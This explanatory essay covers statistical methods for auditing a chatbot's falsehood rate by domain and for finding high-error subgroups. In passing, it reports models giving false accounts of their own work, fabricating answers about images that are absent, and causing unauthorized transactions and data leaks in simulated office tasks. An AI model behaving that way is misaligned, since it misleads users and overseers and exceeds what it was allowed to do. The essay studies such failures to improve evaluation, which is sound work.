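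A model can meet an overall limit and still exceed the same limit in particular categories. OpenAI tested how often GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes in simulated office work, using tasks with deliberate traps. With its default instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, the model caused such outcomes in 3.0% of cases overall, but the rate was 4.3% for unauthorized transactions and 4.5% for data leaks. It would just meet a 3% limit on the overall rate but exceed a 3% limit in both of those categories. The instructions had lowered the overall rate from 3.4% to 3.0%, while the rate for data leaks went from 4.3% to 4.5%, a change small enough to be chance.

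A developer also needs a reason for choosing 3%. For a high-risk domain, one option is to compare the model with what people would otherwise use, such as a search engine or a free advice line. If these give false information 5% of the time, a 3% limit would be a real improvement. Compared with a lawyer's error rate, 3% may be far too lenient.

### How much proof to require

A sample rate of 2.9% doesn't establish that the true rate is below 3%, so a pass rule has to specify how to treat a domain when the sample leaves doubt. The rule could pass a domain only if the sample shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. It could instead compare the sample rate directly with the limit, or fail a domain only if the sample shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is above the limit. The table gives the consequences of each rule for a domain with 300 checked answers.

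| A domain passes if | False answers allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% | At 4% | At 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sample shows a rate below 3% | 3 | 15% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| The sample rate is at most 3% | 9 | 92% | 24% | Under 0.1% |
| The sample does not show a rate above 3% | 14 | 99.9% | 78% | 1.6% |

A rule that requires proof that the rate is below 3% fails most models that meet the limit when the auditor checks only 300 answers per domain. A domain with a true rate of 2% would pass only 15% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the auditor would have to check roughly 1,600 answers in the domain. If the developer can't afford that many checks, the rule in effect sets a much lower limit, because only a domain with a true rate well under 1% would pass reliably.

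The most lenient standard has the opposite weakness, passing a domain with a true rate of 4% more than three-quarters of the time. It is also easier to pass with a small sample. With 40 law answers, the domain would fail only if at least four were false, so a model with a true rate of 8% would pass about 60% of the time. A lenient standard therefore needs a minimum sample size to prevent developers from passing by checking very few answers.

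Comparing the sample rate with the limit is simple and treats both kinds of mistake more evenly, but domains close to the limit pass or fail mostly by luck. In the invented chatbot, finance has a true rate of exactly 3% and would fail 41% of audits with 300 answers.

The choice matters for the aggregate rate as well. The audit in the first table gives 2.24% with an interval of 1.8% to 3.1%, so the chatbot would fail a rule that required the whole interval to be below 3%. That interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Only rates that are too high matter for a pass rule, so it would be reasonable to put the full 5% on that side, which lowers the upper end to 2.9% and lets the chatbot pass. A developer who could choose between these intervals after seeing the results could therefore decide whether the chatbot passes.

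### The case for a single figure

The strongest practical argument for judging a model by its aggregate rate is that fewer good models fail by chance. Suppose a model has a true falsehood rate of 2% in all five domains, and the auditor checks 800 casual answers and 300 in each of the other four domains. The model has about a 30% chance of failing if its sample rate must be at most 3% in every domain, but less than a 1% chance if only the aggregate rate must meet that limit.

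A long table of results can easily show changes that are due to chance. In its forecasts of rule violations, OpenAI tested each category for a change between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in each, without correcting for the number of categories. With ten categories, that could produce one apparent change on average even if the models were identical. This is reasonable for finding possible problems to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for blocking a release.

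An auditor can solve most of this problem by failing a domain only when the sample gives strong evidence that its true rate is above 3%. The good model's chance of failing somewhere then drops from about 30% to about 0.5%. The invented chatbot would still fail in law almost every time and in medicine 98% of the time. The drawback is that current events, at 4%, would usually pass. That seems acceptable for a domain where most mistakes are minor, and an auditor who disagrees can check more answers there.

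A single figure also lets buyers and regulators rank two models for truthfulness when one is better in law and the other in medicine, but the comparison is fair only if both audits use the same weights, definitions and grader. OpenAI cautions that even its own safety scores are generally not comparable from one system card to the next, because policies, graders and datasets change. When two audits do use the same weights, definitions and grader, their stratum rates are comparable too, so a hospital can compare the models on medicine alone.

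The aggregate rate is also harder to manipulate through the choice of strata. Under a rule that applies to every domain, a developer could remove one of the failures by merging current events with casual chat, for a combined rate of 1.5%, but the aggregate rate would stay the same. This risk of manipulation is a good reason to have someone other than the developer define the strata and to publish the definitions before the audit. It is a weaker reason to drop the limits on individual domains, since using only the aggregate rate has the same effect as merging all the domains.

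A single figure can also improve while a serious problem gets worse. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of ordinary traffic, down from 7.7% for its predecessor. The category includes fabricated facts and citations as well as false accounts of the model's own work. But when OpenAI asked about images it had removed from the prompt, the new model answered anyway in 54% of cases, up from 34%. That share rose to 89% when the prompt required a fixed format, such as a single number, that prevented the model from pointing out that the image was missing. OpenAI published both results, but a pass rule based only on ordinary traffic would have counted the new model as a clear success.

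For most audits, the best rule is probably a limit on the aggregate rate plus separate limits for a few high-risk domains. The aggregate limit detects a general decline in truthfulness, including in domains too small or too harmless to have their own limit. The separate limits protect people whose questions are rare. Using only a few separate limits reduces fact-checking and chance failures, so three limits with at least 300 answers each are better than fifteen with 60 each.

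The rule should also cover repeated attempts. If a domain passes whenever its sample rate is at most 3%, a model with a true rate of 4% has a 24% chance of passing one audit. If the developer can order a new sample after each failure, the chance of passing at least one of five audits is 74%. An auditor can prevent this by pooling the samples from all audits of the same version, or by requiring a change to the model before a new attempt. Either way, the published report should list the failed audits along with the one the model passed.

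## Testing whether the strata hide high error rates

A stratum's error rate can hide a much higher rate in a subgroup, as in the earlier example of simple and complicated legal questions. Suppose nine-tenths of the invented chatbot's medical questions are about wellness, such as sleep and diet, and one-tenth are about how much of a medicine to take. If 5% of the wellness answers and 35% of the dosing answers are false, the rate for medicine is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%. This is the same rate as before, so the published table would not reveal the high error rate for dosing.

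Dosing questions are 0.5% of all traffic. With Neyman allocation, an audit of 2,000 answers includes 203 from medicine, and about 20 of those concern doses. The auditor should expect seven of the 20 to be false, along with nine of the 183 wellness answers. The 95% interval for seven out of 20 is 18% to 57%, which is good evidence that the error rate for dosing answers is much higher than the 8% for medicine overall. The auditor will see this only by separating those 20 answers from the rest.

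A reviewer looking for such groups needs the sampled queries, the verdict on each answer, and the number of answers each sampled answer represents. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* similarly calls for the information that identifies relevant subsets of medical images. If privacy rules prevent the auditor from sharing queries, they can run the reviewer's tests and publish the results.

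### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in software that reads X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, they use the term "hidden stratification" for the presence of unrecognized subgroups within a category on which a model may do much worse, and they tried three ways of finding them.

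In the first, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels every case. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures. The model had found 98.1% of them, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of a less common type. The figure for subtle fractures comes from 38 cases.

In the second method, an expert reads the model's mistakes and looks for a pattern. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a model that detects collapsed lungs noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so patients without one are generally those still in danger. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain,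 the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated and so least needed the software.

The third method automatically clusters similar images and compares error rates between clusters. It worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. But on a set of bone and joint X-rays, it failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

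In both the medical stratum of a falsehood audit and the collapsed-lung cases in this study, a large, easy group dominates the average and the serious cases are rarer. The causes may differ, because the image model had probably learned to recognize the drain itself, and dosing questions have no obvious equivalent. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter in medical imaging do not always match the recorded patient data. A falsehood auditor has an advantage here because the text of a query usually shows whether it asks for a dose, so a reviewer can define a new group even after the audit is finished.

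Oakden-Rayner and colleagues conclude that regulators should not certify a medical imaging model without careful testing for hidden stratification. The same requirement seems reasonable for a chatbot that answers medical questions.

### Groups that look fine until someone combines them

Breaking a stratum down further, one attribute at a time, can still miss a high error rate. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a program that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the program accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so it looks fair on either attribute alone. But it rejects every black woman and every white man. They call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intended it.

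The same thing could happen in the invented chatbot's law stratum. Suppose the four combinations below are equally common.

| | England | Scotland | Both nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 2% | 28% | 15% |
| Employment | 28% | 2% | 15% |
| Both subjects | 15% | 15% | 15% |

A report with one table by subject and another by nation would show an error rate of 15% in every row, although a Scottish tenant gets a false answer 14 times as often as an English tenant.

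Such exact cancellation would be unlikely, but milder versions occur in real data. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, examined a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied significantly between combinations of age and race, but separate breakdowns by age and by race did not reveal this. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which common methods for making models fair often met their targets for single groups but missed them substantially for combinations of groups.

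Checking every combination is difficult. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can find the worst combination in every dataset, though ordinary machine-learning methods often do well in practice. A falsehood auditor will run out of checked answers long before running out of computing power. Ten yes-or-no properties of a query make 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 2,000 averages about two answers per combination.

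To handle tiny groups, Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap from the overall rate by its share of the population and limit the product. This is statistically sensible, but it would hide the high error rate in dosing answers. That rate is 32.8 percentage points above the overall rate, but dosing answers are only 0.5% of the total, so the product is just 0.16 points. Within medicine, their gap is 27 points and their share is 10%, so the product is 2.7 points. An auditor using this rule should therefore apply it within each consequential stratum rather than to all traffic at once.

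### Clustering the queries

A reviewer who doesn't know which properties matter can start by letting software group the queries. One version, adapted from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, works as follows:

1. A language model describes what each checked query requires, leaving out the specific content. "How much ibuprofen can my six-year-old take?" might become "finding a safe dose for a child."
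2. A second program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering program divides each stratum into groups, then divides those groups again.
4. The reviewer calculates the falsehood rate in each group and reads the queries in the worst ones.

Zeng and colleagues developed the method for benchmarks. On a set of math problems, GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI has since replaced, correctly answered 75.1% of those on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those on using trigonometry to analyze shapes. Their program tests whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen level. It reports a group as a weakness only if its sufficiently large subgroups are also weak, so poor results in abstract algebra alone do not cause it to report all of algebra as weak. The program does not correct for the number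 of tests, so the groups it reports are better treated as possible weaknesses.

What a reviewer finds can depend on how the questions are clustered. Klearman and colleagues got their cleanest clusters by extracting the people, products and technical concepts in documents, merging different names for the same thing, and grouping those that often appear together. That suited a search system, but in a falsehood audit it would probably put a question about what ibuprofen treats next to one about how much a child can take. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to their task. Clusters based on a model's internal representations may therefore miss that variation even when it causes errors. At least two kinds of clustering are worth trying.

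Even good clusters are small, since dividing 203 medical answers into ten clusters leaves about 20 in each. But clustering takes little work, so the reviewer can also cluster all of the roughly 2,500 medical queries among the 50,000 that the auditor sorted. If a large cluster contains hardly any checked answers, the audit provides little evidence about it, and the reviewer can ask for more checks there.

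Strata with the same falsehood rate can also differ in how dangerous their falsehoods are. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) notes that a model can be equally accurate on two groups of questions but overconfident on only one. Users are probably more likely to act on a wrong dose if the answer sounds certain.

### Searching for bad subgroups without raising false alarms

Instead of clustering, a reviewer can test a long list of properties, such as whether a query mentions a child, asks for a number or runs to more than 50 words. The highest error rate among these groups may be due to chance, as with the worst stratum in an audit. Among 100 subgroups of 50 answers, each with a true error rate of 2%, about two will show a rate of 8% or more. The chance that at least one will do so is 83%.

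A reviewer who suspects that a subgroup has a high error rate needs to check new answers from it. The answers that raised the suspicion can't confirm it, because the reviewer chose the subgroup for its bad results. Suppose the reviewer checks 200 new answers and confirms the problem only if at least ten are false. A subgroup with a true error rate of 2% has a 0.7% chance of meeting that condition, and one with a true rate of 8% has a 96% chance.

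Dosing would pass this test easily. If dosing answers were no worse than other medical answers, the chance that seven or more of the 16 falsehoods in medicine fell among the 20 dosing answers would be only about one in 5,000. That is strong evidence even after trying 100 properties. The 50,000 sorted queries include about 250 on dosing, enough for 200 fresh checks. If 70 of those answers were false, the interval for the dosing error rate would be 29% to 42%.

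A subgroup also has to be definable from the query, without knowing whether the answer was judged false. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model performs very badly on the group of cases it got wrong. A legitimate subgroup could be "questions about doses for children", but not a list of 14 unrelated questions with false answers.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a search procedure called Janus on Claude Haiku 4.5. Janus starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties and splits the checked answers into two parts. In the first part, it compares the error rates of answers with and without each property, then repeats the comparison with the yes-or-no labels randomly shuffled to show how large a difference chance can produce. Properties with larger differences are tested again on the second part, where the difference must have the same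 direction and be at least ten percentage points.

Janus found a pattern that the researchers had planted in 160 questions about linked tables. The model was wrong 65% of the time when the central task took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. On a sample from LongBench v2, a public benchmark of questions about documents, one property showed a difference of 36 points in the first part of the data and 5 in the second. A report based on the first part alone would have described a large weakness that may not exist.

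When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, Janus still reported at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials with the LongBench setup. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction for the number of properties tested, did so in only 1.4%, so an auditor might as well use that instead.

Both approaches can also miss real problems. In simulations with 115 to 160 answers, Janus confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and its detection rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points. These simulations assumed a 40% error rate outside the subgroup, and differences are easier to detect when errors are rarer. Still, a report that a search found no bad subgroups should state how large a difference the search could have detected.

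Labeling thousands of queries by whether they belong to a suspected subgroup also takes work. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduced this work by having a program choose which cases a person should label, mainly those whose membership was most uncertain. The method achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels for several subgroups of errors in detecting toxic comments.

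### Having someone else redraw the strata

The people who defined the original strata tend to suggest properties that fit their own view of the subject. An outside group with different expertise, such as pharmacists or advisers at a tenants' organization, can divide the same queries again. The group should see the queries but not the fact-check verdicts, write its own definitions of the strata, and assign every query to one. The auditor then uses the existing fact-checks to recalculate the error rate in each new stratum.

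Each checked answer must keep its original weight when strata are redrawn. In the earlier audit, with 400 checked answers per domain and a million answers a month, a checked medical answer represents 125 answers and a checked answer in casual chat represents 1,750. Suppose the pharmacists create a stratum for children's medicines, and it contains 12 checked answers from medicine and two from casual chat. The 12 represent 1,500 answers and the two represent 3,500, so a single false answer in casual chat would raise the stratum's rate by 35 percentage points. Redrawn strata that cross the old boundaries often need more checked answers before their rates are reliable.

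The aggregate rate should stay the same, because every answer still has the same verdict and weight. If it changes, the calculation contains a mistake. The useful comparison is between the worst strata in the two divisions. If the original division's worst rate is 15% and the pharmacists' is 35%, the reviewer has found a high error rate that the published table doesn't show.

### Reweighting for the worst case

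A reviewer can also test whether the aggregate rate depends on a favorable choice of weights. This requires a plausible range for each domain's share of traffic, based on usage in other months, countries or products. To find the highest aggregate rate, the reviewer sets every share to its minimum, then raises the share of the domain with the highest falsehood rate as far as its range allows, then the next highest, until the shares add up to 100%. Raising the shares of the domains with the lowest falsehood rates first gives the lowest aggregate rate. The ranges below are invented.

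| Domain | Falsehood rate | Plausible share | Shares for the lowest aggregate | Shares for the highest aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 1% | 60% to 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Current events | 4% | 10% to 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Finance | 3% | 5% to 12% | 5% | 6% |
| Medicine | 8% | 4% to 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Law | 15% | 1% to 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Aggregate rate | | | 1.82% | 2.98% |

The chatbot just meets a 3% limit even with the least favorable plausible weights, before allowing for sampling error. But this calculation assumes that the error rate within each stratum is fixed. If the share of dosing questions within medicine doubled to 20%, the error rate for medicine would rise to 11% and the highest aggregate rate to 3.28%.

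Reweighting can noticeably change results on real benchmarks. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) studied 19 benchmarks and 36 models, and grouped questions on which a model behaved similarly. When they removed questions from overrepresented groups, accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a reading test, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a biomedical test.

They recommend publishing a score called Harmony, which is close to 1 when performance is spread evenly across groups. It would be a poor test of whether a stratum hides a subgroup with a high falsehood rate, because it also depends on group sizes. For wellness and dosing, the score would be 0.17. Even if the two had identical falsehood rates, it would be only 0.47, because there are nine times as many wellness questions.

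Li and colleagues measure how badly a model does on the worst group that makes up at least a given share of all cases, so they don't have to choose ranges for the weights. With the invented chatbot's five domains, the worst 1% of answers are all in law and have a falsehood rate of 15%. If dosing had its own stratum, the worst 1% would be half dosing and half law, with a rate of 25%. The estimated worst-case rate is therefore highest when the reviewer has already found the right subgroups.

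The reviewer can also run the calculation in reverse, choosing a maximum acceptable rate and finding the smallest group size at which even the worst group meets it. For a limit of 3%, that size is 62% of the chatbot's answers, counting only groups made by mixing the five domains. Smaller groups can exceed the limit even though the aggregate rate is 2.24%.

Instead of using fixed domains, Li and colleagues' method can train a model to predict errors from other information, including the text of a query. This could find high-error groups that nobody has named, but a falsehood audit might provide only about 100 false answers to train on. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that some groups are harder than others for any model. A false answer about a dose is just as dangerous when the question is hard, but the difficulty matters when judging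 whether a better model could have avoided the error.

### Asking what the audit left out

None of these tests can find a problem in queries that the auditor removed before sampling. Ren and colleagues started with a million conversations and kept only those in English with exactly two exchanges. They also dropped duplicates, incomplete conversations, conversations with redacted names, conversations flagged as unsafe, and those with queries shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. This left about 48,000. They then excluded stories and computer code, which left about 25,600, or 2.6% of the original million.

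The filters serve sensible purposes, such as making annotation manageable, but together they could remove many consequential questions. People without a lawyer often describe a dispute at length and name the other party, so the filters for length and redacted names may both have removed legal questions. The filter for unsafe conversations could have removed questions about overdoses.

A reviewer should ask for the number of queries that each filter removed, then have someone sort 200 of the removed queries by domain and risk level, which requires no fact-checking. If 6% of the removed queries concern law, compared with 2% of all traffic, the auditor should fact-check a sample of the answers to them.

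Queries can also be missing because nobody thought to include them. Klearman and colleagues describe a search system that did very well on questions they had prepared with a customer. When they put the system into trial use, they found their questions did not accurately represent the real ones.

### Fixing the strata in advance

Publishing the strata, weights and pass rule before anyone sees the results stops an auditor from hiding a domain's high error rate by merging it with other domains, or from picking the weights that give an overall error rate of 1.8% instead of 3.0%. A reviewer can then compare the dated plan with the report.

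A fixed plan also carries any mistake in its strata into every later audit. For example, treating medicine as a single stratum could keep hiding a high error rate in dosing answers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that new treatments and previously unseen diseases can make a list of subgroups obsolete at any time, and new laws or product features could do the same to the strata of a falsehood audit. Klearman and colleagues observe that teams naturally improve whatever a benchmark measures, so if the strata are published, a model could get better on them without improving much elsewhere.

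A good compromise is to fix the main strata and announce an exploratory search in the same plan. With 2,000 checks available, for example, the auditor could use 1,600 on the main strata and reserve 400 for confirming suspicious subgroups, enough for two confirmations with 200 fresh answers each. The smaller main sample would make the standard errors about 12% larger. The plan should describe how the search will work and what counts as confirmation, and the report should state how many subgroups were examined, including false alarms.

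The auditor would still apply the pass rule to the main strata as planned. A confirmed subgroup would become a main stratum in the next audit, but waiting that long is hard to defend if a third of the answers about doses are false. The plan could include a second rule, such as blocking the release if the lower end of the 95% interval for a confirmed high-risk subgroup is above 10%. With 70 false answers out of 200, dosing would fail that rule even though the error rate for medicine as a whole is 8%.
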